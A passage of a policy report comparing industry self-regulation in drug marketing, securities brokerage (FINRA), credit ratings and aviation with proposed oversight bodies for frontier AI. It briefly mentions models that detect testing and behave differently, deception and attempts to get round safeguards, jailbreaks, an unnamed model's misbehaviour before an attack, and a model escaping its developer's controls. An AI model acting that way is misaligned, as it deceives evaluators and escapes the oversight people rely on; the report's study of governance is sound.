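| Charges as a share of drug sales, 2009–2012 | 0.0051% | 0.014% |

The breach rates are shares of complaints, so they don't show what proportion of all drug advertising broke the rules. One British advertisement that breached the code claimed there were no long-term cardiovascular concerns about the diabetes drug Actos, without mentioning that it could cause heart failure. The code bodies classed nearly one in five breaches as particularly serious, and seven large companies each committed more than ten of these.

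Sweden and Britain found breaches in very different ways. Swedish companies had to send copies of their advertisements to a doctor appointed by the association, whose checks led to 430 cases. The British authority also had to monitor advertising, but this led to only two cases. It relied on complaints from others, including 45 current or former industry employees. Doctors and employees can report breaches that don't appear in advertisements, and Britain ruled on serious cases involving sales representatives and hospitality, while Sweden recorded none. Each system probably missed many breaches that the other would have caught.

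Zetterqvist and colleagues concluded that self-regulation had failed to deter misconduct, partly because companies were charged so little for it. The British charges came to about €51 for every €1 million of sales. That is too little by the logic of the five-firm illustration, because a successful drug advertisement can easily earn more than €3,600. In Sweden, Bayer kept making claims about how quickly its impotence drug Levitra worked, even after three successive rulings against the company.

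In the United States, the Justice Department recovered nearly $10.5 billion from drug companies in whistleblower lawsuits between January 2009 and September 2012, equal to 0.8% of prescription drug sales. That share was more than 150 times the British one, although the British charges were meant only to help cover the cost of running the system. Some critics thought even the American sums were too small to change companies' behaviour.

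Europe has had few scandals of this kind. Its drug companies may behave better, but its whistleblowers also lack the financial rewards available to Americans. *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation* (Vilhelmsson, Davis and Mulinari, 2016) makes the comparison for "off-label" promotion, the marketing of a drug for uses that regulators have not approved. European Union law bans this promotion, but in Britain an industry body supervises compliance.

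The British and Swedish bodies enforce their codes. Each ruled against companies more than once a week and published its reasons, whereas the American chemical association had never expelled a company for ignoring its codes when King and Lenox studied it. Because the rulings are published, outsiders can count the breaches, as Zetterqvist and colleagues did to build their case against the system.

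### The suspension of Novo Nordisk

In March 2023, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) suspended the Danish company Novo Nordisk for two years, its strongest ordinary sanction. The company had offered a weight-management course that mentioned only its own product and had not made its involvement clear, according to FDAnews' *Britain’s Pharma Association Suspends Novo Nordisk’s Membership*. The ABPI said it was the eighth sanction of this severity in 40 years.

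Novo Nordisk lost its place on the association's board and its access to industry briefings. It still had to follow the code, submit to further audits and report on its progress every quarter. It could keep selling its drugs because the association has no power over their approval. Outside the industry, the Royal College of General Practitioners, which represents family doctors, said it had ended a partnership with the company and returned its outstanding funds (RCGP, 2023).

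The association readmitted Novo Nordisk in March 2025 after the audits, as Pharmacy Business' *Novo Nordisk’s ABPI suspension lifted after two years* reports. The case is good evidence that a trade association will discipline a powerful member, even one with a seat on its board, but weaker evidence that such discipline changes behaviour. Pink Sheet's *UK ABPI Suspends Novo Nordisk Over Code Breach* reports another ruling against the company over its work with pharmacists, though with a lighter censure.

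### Which half frontier AI resembles

AI developers run their own safety tests, just as drug companies run their own trials. But an AI developer also decides what counts as passing and whether to release the model. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research twice in 2026 without needing outside agreement, whereas a drug company has to meet the FDA's standard of evidence.

An American frontier model needs no federal approval, so in that respect it is closer to a drug before 1938 than to one today. The comparison is unfair to developers in one way, because they look for serious dangers before release, while Massengill's laboratory checked little more than its drug's taste.

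Safety frameworks are more like marketing codes than drug approval, because the industry both writes and applies the rules. But frontier AI lacks the best parts of the British system. When OpenAI continued some work on Astra in August 2026, a critic who thought this broke its Preparedness Framework had no panel to ask for a published ruling.

Developers could set up a panel like the PMCPA's much faster than a government could build an FDA for AI, but the panel would need people able to bring complaints. Any doctor or rival company can read a drug advertisement, but few people outside a developer can see its internal tests. The panel would therefore depend on complaints from employees and embedded evaluators, who would need to be free to report what they had seen.

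### Where the comparison with drug trials fails

A drug company might test a blood-pressure drug by giving it to half of a group of patients and a placebo to the rest, then comparing their blood pressure after three months. The FDA can judge the result because the drug has a defined use and an endpoint, a measurable outcome chosen in advance. A general-purpose model has no defined use or endpoint. It may write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, and no trial could cover everything people will do with it.

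Researchers can define an endpoint for some dangers. For example, they could give one group of novices a model and another group only the internet, then count how many in each complete a difficult laboratory task. Choosing an endpoint for sabotage or loss of control is much harder, because these events may be rare and because a model, unlike a drug, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

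An approved drug also keeps the same formula, while AI developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that these changes can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A long review would be poorly suited to products that change this often. OpenAI raised the alarm about Astra on 7 August 2026 and released the model on 3 September. If it had applied for approval on the day it raised the alarm, a regulator with 180 days to decide could have taken until 3 February 2027.

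Approval before release would also come too late for some dangers, such as those from the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Thalidomide is a closer parallel than approved drugs because it harmed American children before the FDA had approved it for any use. Drug companies must now submit evidence to the FDA before they first test a new drug on people. A similar rule for AI would apply before a developer began a risky training run or gave a new model access to its internal systems. The regulator would need a way to tell which runs were risky before they started.

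## Securities brokers: FINRA under the Securities and Exchange Commission

An American stockbroker expelled by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has to stop dealing with the public, whereas Novo Nordisk kept selling its drugs while suspended from the British trade association. FINRA is a private non-profit corporation funded by brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules and reviews its penalties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been exploring a similar body for AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

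### How a trade association gained public power

In 1934 Congress put the stock exchanges under the new SEC. But much trading took place "over the counter", between thousands of scattered dealers who agreed prices by telephone. A Senate committee feared that supervising them all directly would need many new branch offices and a lot of public money. The Maloney Act of 1938 instead let dealers form associations that would write rules and discipline their members under SEC supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year and never had a serious rival.

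Membership was formally voluntary, but the Act let members refuse outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a firm that stayed out could hardly make money from new share issues. In 1983 Congress required nearly every firm that dealt with the public to join. Unlike a chemical company, which could leave Responsible Care and keep making chemicals, a broker could no longer escape its association's rules by resigning.

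William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when the Maloney Act passed, compared the government's role in self-regulation to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door in the hope of never using it. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid depends on the same kind of threat. In 1975 Congress made the threat more credible by requiring the SEC to approve most rule changes and letting it rewrite the rules itself.

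FINRA was formed in July 2007, when the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated brokerage firms. The largest brokers had answered to both and disliked the duplication. Small firms gave up some of their voting power in the merger, and the NASD offered every member $35,000, which it said would come from the expected savings.

### Examinations, fines and expulsions

At the end of 2023, FINRA oversaw about 3,300 firms and 630,000 individual brokers. It spends well over $1 billion a year, raised largely through charges on firms' income, staff and trades. It examines each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often.

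Most disciplinary cases end in a settlement. If a firm contests the charges, a hearing officer employed by FINRA normally decides the case with two people from the industry. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. The SEC has a part at every stage:

| Matter | What FINRA does | What the SEC can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Drafts them | Approve or reject most changes, or amend the rules itself |
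| Inspections | Examines member firms | Examine the same firms, and FINRA too |
| Penalties | Fines, suspends or expels firms and bars individuals | Cancel or reduce a penalty, but not increase it |
| FINRA's own failures | Answers to its board | Censure FINRA, remove its officers or revoke its registration |

FINRA imposed nearly $90 million in fines in 2023. Its largest penalty was against the trading app Robinhood, which agreed in June 2021 to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million to customers over failings that included misleading information and system outages. FINRA expels firms much less often than it fines them. It expelled 16 in 2018, six in 2019 and two in 2020. Expulsions may have fallen because brokers behaved better or because FINRA became more lenient, and we can't tell which from the counts alone.

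Anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary record on a free FINRA website, whereas the nuclear institute keeps its grades secret. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used these records to show that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Roughly half of those found to have misbehaved lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost them were working in the industry again within a year, so publicity evidently did not deter many employers. The study cannot show how much worse brokers would behave without FINRA, because almost all of them belong to it.

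People who think FINRA has regulated badly generally can't sue it for damages, because federal courts give it the same immunity as a public regulator. They also can't use the Freedom of Information Act to request records from it, because it is private. The main safeguards are therefore the SEC and FINRA's board. In recent years the board has had 11 public governors, ten from the industry and FINRA's chief executive. The public governors outnumber the industry's, as FINRA's by-laws require, but hold only half the seats.

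Even that advantage may not be secure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a worry about "composition drift", in which the public representatives' conflicts of interest change over time and move the whole board away from the public's priorities.

### The missing odd eighths

FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, had a more obvious conflict of interest. In 1971 it launched Nasdaq, an electronic market on which its members competed as dealers, and it was supposed to both promote and police that market. A dealer quotes a price at which it will buy a share and a slightly higher one at which it will sell, and keeps the difference, or spread.

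In 1991, American share prices moved in eighths of a dollar. William Christie and Paul Schultz's *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994) compared 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares from that year with similar shares on other exchanges. For 70 of the 100, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths, though such prices were common on the other exchanges.

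If all dealers quote prices only in even eighths of a dollar, the spread can't fall below a quarter of a dollar. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes would lose at least $250. With a spread of an eighth of a dollar, the loss would be $125.

Christie and Schultz tested innocent explanations, such as differences in trading activity, and found that none accounted for the pattern. They had no direct evidence of an agreement, so they only asked whether dealers were tacitly colluding. The dealers' reaction when newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994 made collusion more plausible. In a second paper, with Jeffrey Harris, Christie and Schultz showed that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began to use odd eighths on the 27th, and that average spreads in those shares fell by nearly half.

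### What the SEC found in 1996

The SEC's own report on the NASD, published in August 1996, found that dealers had followed a pricing convention and had harassed or refused to trade with those who broke it. The NASD had seen signs of the convention for years without properly investigating them. It had acted more energetically against a group of small trading firms whose rapid orders were costing the dealers money. The report also found that dealers had too much influence over the committees that set the NASD's priorities and disciplined its members.

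This is close to a textbook case of regulatory capture, except that the members who captured the regulator also owned it. Existing rules already required dealers to behave fairly, and the association could punish those who didn't. But it neglected misconduct that profited its most influential members while pursuing misconduct that hurt them.

The SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. The NASD also had to give public and other non-industry members at least half its board seats, use professional hearing officers and protect its regulatory staff from interference by dealers. In 1995, a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman had recommended separating the regulator from the market, and the NASD created a regulatory subsidiary the next year. It sold its remaining stake in Nasdaq in 2006.

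Other public action had at least as much effect. In July 1996 the Justice Department settled an antitrust case against 24 dealers in a settlement that required them to record some of their traders' telephone calls. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits. From January 1997 the SEC required dealers to display customers' orders that offered a better price than the dealers' own. Christie, Schultz and three colleagues found that spreads fell by about 30% for the first shares subject to the new rules.

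The two professors could find the problem because Nasdaq's quotes were available to outsiders. A body that policed AI developers could go longer without addressing lapses that benefit its members, because most of the relevant records would be inside the companies.

### How far a private body can punish

In 2011 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *Fiero v. FINRA* that FINRA could not sue to collect its fines. FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, had fined John Fiero and his firm $1 million, barred him and expelled the firm, which left no other way to make them pay. FINRA's fines work mainly because people who don't pay them cannot stay in the industry.

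Alpine Securities, a Utah firm, was appealing an expulsion order when FINRA accused it of more than 35,000 breaches of a related order and began a fast-track case to expel it at once. Alpine argued in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that the Constitution did not allow a private body to use such power. Under FINRA's rules, most penalties take effect only after the SEC has reviewed them, but an expulsion normally takes effect before any review.

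In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington partly sided with Alpine, ruling that FINRA could continue its case but could not expel the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking a review had passed. The court reasoned that Alpine would otherwise probably be out of business before any public official had considered whether the expulsion was justified. The ruling was preliminary and concerned only fast-track expulsions. It did not decide Alpine's broader argument that the government must appoint FINRA's hearing officers. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

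Later that month the Supreme Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which concerned a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission run a telephone subsidy fund. The court upheld the arrangement because the company advised and the commission kept the power to decide. That reasoning favours FINRA where the SEC actually makes the final decision, but it offers little support for penalties that take effect before the SEC can act.

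A statutory body for frontier AI would face this problem in an emergency. If a model were escaping its developer's controls, a private regulator might want to stop it within hours, but a review by a public agency could take months. Congress could avoid this by having the private body do the technical work and a public official sign the order. Companies could also agree by contract to obey a private body. That would raise fewer constitutional questions but bind only the companies that agreed.

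### Ratings that the borrower paid for

The industry funds FINRA, but a broker cannot switch to another examiner. Companies that sell bonds, by contrast, can choose among credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie studied that four-year gap in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher on average than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated among bonds that were likely to bring larger fees or were of lower quality, as one would expect if the fees were affecting S&P's judgement.

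The consequences were much worse once banks began to sell securities built from thousands of home loans. A bank could show a planned deal to several rating agencies and hire the one whose preliminary view it preferred. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. The commission also blamed poor data and models that underestimated how far house prices could fall, so honest error explains some of the downgrades. But an agency that corrected its models first would have lost business to the others.

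Moody's and S&P together eventually paid more than $2.2 billion to settle federal and state claims. In 2010 the Senate voted to have an independent board assign rating agencies to new deals, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea. Issuers still choose and pay their rating agencies.

The Council on Foreign Relations article calls this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. The comparison suggests that choosing the evaluator matters more than paying for it, since drug companies and brokers also pay for their regulators but can't replace them. Anthropic chose Accenture and pays for its evaluations. A common fund with an independent body to assign evaluators would remove much of the pressure on them, although the companies could still try to influence that body.

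### A stock exchange proposes AI safety standards

Stock exchanges are also self-regulatory organisations, and they write rules for the companies whose shares they list. *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (Traders Magazine, 1 December 2026) announces an unusual set of proposed rules that would require a yearly independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, along with public reporting on them. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, auditors report to the company's own board.

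The entrepreneur Eric Ries founded the Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE) to encourage companies to plan beyond the next few quarters. In 2019 it proposed a rule requiring its listed companies to develop and publish long-term policies (SEC, *Comments on Long-Term Stock Exchange, Inc. (LTSE) Rulemaking*). The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders such as pension funds, welcomed the plan (IR Impact, *CII backs long-term focus of new exchange’s rules*, 2019).

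The SEC approved the resulting principles, and LTSE's *Listing Standards* sets out the five policies that companies must write. One, for instance, explains how executives' pay supports the company's long-term success, but the company decides the pay itself. An outside examination would be a useful addition to this model. But if companies also wrote their own AI policies, the examination would have the same gap as Responsible Care's audits.

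Listing standards normally bind only the companies listed on the exchange that adopts them. Anthropic went public on Nasdaq in November 2026, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), from the Bulgarian site Actualno. An LTSE listing rule would therefore bind it only if it also listed there, as Twilio and Asana did in 2021 while staying on the New York Stock Exchange. A developer that disliked the standards could choose not to list there. At first, the standards would mainly serve as a signal for companies that wanted to reassure investors.

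Such a rule could be much more powerful on a larger exchange because delisting is a serious threat. On 13 November 2026 the SEC approved a rule for NYSE American, an exchange for smaller companies. If a company's average market value over 30 trading days falls below $5 million, the exchange must immediately suspend trading in its shares and begin to delist it. National Law Review's *SEC Approves NYSE American’s $5 Million Minimum Market Capitalization Requirement* also reports that a similar Nasdaq proposal is on hold while the SEC reviews it.

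Some exchange rules need no such approval in advance. When LTSE changed its fees in April 2026, the change took effect on filing (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Long-Term Stock Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness*, 2026). For a substantial new listing standard, the SEC ordinarily publishes the proposal and invites comments, then has 45 days from publication to approve it, reject it or open a longer inquiry. With extensions, the process can last 240 days. If the SEC published the AI proposal on 15 December 2026, for example, the final deadline would be 12 August 2027.

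The SEC would have to decide whether the rule is consistent with the Securities Exchange Act, not whether any company's AI safeguards were good enough. The Act requires exchanges to protect investors and the public interest but forbids them to regulate matters unrelated to its purposes. In 2021 the SEC approved a Nasdaq listing rule that required companies to disclose the diversity of their boards and explain any lack of it. A federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down that approval in December 2024, by nine votes to eight, because it found the rule too weakly connected to the Act's aims, such as preventing fraud and manipulation.

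LTSE can make a stronger case on AI. A serious accident could destroy much of a company's value, and shareholders can't judge that risk if only the company describes its safeguards. But this argument is about losses to investors, and a model that helped someone attack a hospital might cost its developer's shareholders very little. Tying LTSE's standards more closely to shareholders' money, to satisfy the Act, would give companies less reason to guard against that kind of harm.

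## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to build a self-regulator modeled on FINRA, but the association they already belong to, the Frontier Model Forum, is much weaker. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023, the same month they made their first pledges at the White House. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum still had the same six members in June 2026, and xAI was not one of them.

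### The Forum's members, money and work

Under the criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company that wants to join must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also publish guidelines for managing the models' dangers, have a review process that can delay a release, and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years.

Members' fees fund the Forum, and their representatives make up its board. Most of the six people named in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) work on policy, such as Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. At the nuclear institute, by contrast, the chief executives have to face one another. When the Forum launched, it promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds (*Our purpose*), but the account of its governance in *Our mission* mentions only the members'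 board. The Forum's policy against lobbying gives it one advantage over the Canadian chemical association, which lobbied while running Responsible Care, although the Forum's members lobby for themselves.

The Forum's revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. FINRA spends more than 300 times the 2025 figure. OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity cost over $500,000 a day, which would have used up the Forum's 2025 revenue in less than six days.

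The Forum spends much of its effort on guidance. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports published by the end of July 2026. One brief sorts biological test results into those to make public, those to share only with trusted experts and those a company should keep to itself. Another describes the point at which a model's biological abilities call for more safeguards. The Forum's working groups cover biological, cyber and nuclear dangers, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks. These topics are close to the priorities members had already chosen, and no group deals with jobs or privacy.

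The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that its founding companies set up with charitable donors in late 2023. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant helped the research group SecureBio build a 322-question test of how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test, so a single developer would have little reason to pay for it.

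The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund at first. In June 2025 it announced that it was winding down. The Forum, which is the developers' own association, took over and now decides which outside researchers get the money.

By late November 2026 the Forum had also released a scale for rating "jailbreaks", techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards forbid. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score how much dangerous ability the jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December and plans to check whether different assessors reach similar ratings. If they do, auditors will have a common measure for at least one kind of failure, but a company that finds a severe jailbreak will still decide for itself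 how quickly to fix it.

### Warnings shared in private

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds: flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and dangerous new abilities, including hacking and acting autonomously. Sharing is voluntary, and at that stage only members could take part.

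Eleven months later, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance on requests that could serve harmless or harmful ends. The Forum did not report how many warnings members had sent or name a flaw that a member had fixed as a result. It hopes to extend the exchange to other frontier developers.

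Keeping the warnings private is reasonable, since a published list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. The nuclear institute is also secretive, but it sends people into each plant, so it can find problems that a utility has missed or would rather hide, while the Forum depends on what members choose to tell it. The agreement arguably covered the misbehaviour that OpenAI's staff noticed weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but it did not oblige OpenAI to warn anyone, and there is no public evidence that the company did.

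Companies may also brief governments voluntarily, and the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for clearer legal protections to encourage this. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, similarly asked Congress for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows competitors to tell each other, and on when information that a company volunteers to an agency might become public.

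The Forum has very little power over a member that ignores its advice. It cannot fine the company, inspect it or delay a release, and its published criteria cover admission but not expulsion. A company that left or was expelled would miss the workshops and shared warnings but could keep selling the same models.

### Hassabis's plan for a review before release

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a much stronger body, modelled on FINRA, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The American government would oversee it, industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

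The Standards Authority would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. A model that scored above the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whichever country it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Its developer would share it for review up to 30 days before release. The authority would test it for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round its safeguards, and would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security. At first the authority would consult developers when writing the tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, because a company that knows the questions can train a model to answer them.

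Review would be voluntary at first. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis also thought the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis had a practical reason to want fixed rules. In June, the Trump administration had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Ayres and Braithwaite would have expected him to want fixed rules, since the companies had just learnt how much an unpredictable government could harm them.

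The window is "up to" 30 days, so a developer could hand over a model two days before release and still comply. Even the full 30 days would be tight. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, and in that time it had to add safeguards as well as run tests. Like drug approval, the review would be tied to release, so it would also miss models that a company used only internally.

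Hassabis did not explain who would decide when the process was robust enough to become compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who leads the safety research group LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory one. FINRA's history supports his concern, since membership of its predecessor stayed formally voluntary for more than 40 years.

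### How the plan lost its public supervisor

Hassabis's rivals were mostly polite about the idea. Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", Elon Musk thought it was a good starting point, and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella endorsed it. David Sacks, who generally opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct federal regulation, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026).

Within three days of the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had helped develop the proposal, and the SEC would supervise the new body as it supervises FINRA. The SEC knows how to oversee a self-regulator, but its staff have little experience testing AI models. The plan would probably have needed legislation from Congress at some point, because FINRA's power to exclude a broker from the industry depends on federal law.

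A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that the White House had told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to find consensus in the industry before the government became involved. That condition gives any large developer something close to a veto. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects coordination across the industry and argues that each company should take responsibility for its own products (ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026)).

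The three companies kept talking, and on 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### What the Standards Authority might do

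The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Nearly everything else known about it comes from The Information's unnamed sources, often through other outlets that have not confirmed the story. By these accounts, the Authority would:

- support outside organisations that test models before release;
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents;
- define what companies' voluntary safety commitments should mean in practice;
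- set the qualifications for independent auditors.

The companies' working group had not agreed on whether the Authority should also test models. Some members favoured this because they thought CAISI, the federal testing centre, lacked the resources to test thoroughly. CAISI's director also resigned in July after about three months in the job, amid a struggle between agencies over which should lead on AI.

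Two former White House officials were candidates for chief executive: Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under Biden. The shortlist for chair included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, an investor. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. Both know the field well but have ties to organizations in it. Barnes runs METR, whose staff would presumably have to meet any standard the Authority set for evaluators. Christiano advises CAISI and recently joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI.

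At least one news aggregator reported in October that the Authority had already launched, but none of the three companies is known to have confirmed this. All three signed the White House Accord and agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. If the Authority launches in 2027, they will have chosen their auditors before it can decide which auditors are qualified.

### How the plan compares with FINRA

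| Power | Frontier Model Forum | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Voluntary | Voluntary, later a condition of US release | No duty to join | Federal law makes nearly every firm that deals with the public join |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Details not public | Charges on member firms |
| Board | Members' representatives | Mostly independent | Only possible chairs known | Public governors outnumber industry's |
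| Access | What members choose to share | Models up to 30 days before release | Undecided | Examines each firm at least every four years |
| Sanctions | None published | No US release for a model that fails, once review is compulsory | None announced | Fines, suspension and expulsion |
| Public supervisor | None | The US government | None | The SEC |

Hassabis's proposal combines features of FINRA and the FDA. FINRA mostly examines how firms behave and does not approve each new product. The proposed compulsory test before release is closer to the FDA's power over drugs, but a private body funded by the developers would run it.

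The Standards Authority has much less in common with FINRA. It could publish useful rules, and a shared definition of an incident would make it far easier to compare the developers' records. But without a sanction or a public supervisor, it would lack the features that let FINRA deal with a member that refuses to cooperate.

A voluntary body can still have some power over companies if staying out costs them money, as it did for stockbrokers and nuclear utilities. Banks and hospitals could impose a similar cost by refusing to buy models from developers that ignored the Authority's standards. No such arrangement has been announced, and the Authority would need to publish enough information for buyers to know which developers had failed to meet the standards.

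Expulsion would also be harder for the Authority to use than for FINRA, which has thousands of member firms and can expel a few in a year without endangering its budget or its power over the industry. If the Authority started with three members and expelled one, it would lose a third of its membership and any power it had over the company that most needed watching.

### A federal agency, and the warning of the 737 MAX

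Dario Amodei prefers a public regulator. Axios describes his plan as an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, with the power to block unsafe models. A public official would then be responsible for stopping a release, which would avoid the constitutional doubts about private bodies that Alpine Securities raised against FINRA. Congress would have to create and fund the agency, which would have to compete with developers for staff.

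OpenAI supports public regulation while helping to plan the Authority, a private body. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has called on the government to set formal safety standards and create a regulator. Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that frontier AI needed both national and international standards. Supporting regulation is compatible with planning the Authority if the Authority is a first step toward public regulation, but if Congress does nothing, the Authority will be the only part of the plan that exists.

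The FAA's record offers mixed support for Amodei's idea. The agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. About 1,500 Boeing employees checked their own company's designs for the agency, and fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw them. During development, Boeing changed the software so that it could move the horizontal part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Boeing also persuaded the agency to leave the software out of pilots' manuals. In 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines,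 to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA.

Boeing's delegated checkers resemble the internal compliance group in Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, and they faced the pressure he feared. The House transportation committee's final report (September 2020) cites a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure from the company.

The FAA also made serious mistakes. After the first crash, its staff estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came about three months after that estimate.

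An AI agency would face even more pressure to delegate than the FAA did, because the gap in expertise between developers and officials is wider than it was in aviation. A public regulator could still leave testing to the developer's own staff, and it might then learn about a dangerous change as late as the FAA did.

The MAX is still a poor argument for leaving the work to a private body. The FAA grounded the aircraft days after the second crash, later than most other regulators, but it then kept them out of service for 20 months without needing Boeing's consent. Congress tightened delegation instead of abolishing it, and the FAA must now approve the individual employees who do the delegated work. Under delegation, no American airliner crashed with a large loss of life between February 2009 and January 2025.

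### Who should pay for the standards

Critics of Hassabis's plan pointed to FINRA's reputation for leniency. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has complained that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay occasional fines of several million dollars than to comply. FINRA also has the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". In the first year it labeled none, while SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that deserved it. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, which may incline it to judge FINRA harshly, but it is hard to explain why FINRA restricted no firms in an industry with so many repeat offenders.

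Hassabis proposes a board with an independent majority and tests that developers cannot see in advance. Both would help, but companies could still threaten to withhold money if the standards became too strict, at least while membership was voluntary.

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, propose a more thorough remedy. They would divide three jobs among separate bodies with separate funding. One body would write the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and could use no money from AI companies for that work. The companies would instead pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks. A third body would carry out evaluations.

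Developers could then help pay for the system that measures how often a monitor catches an escape, but people with no financial tie to the industry would decide what rate is good enough. The Accord leaves that decision to the companies.

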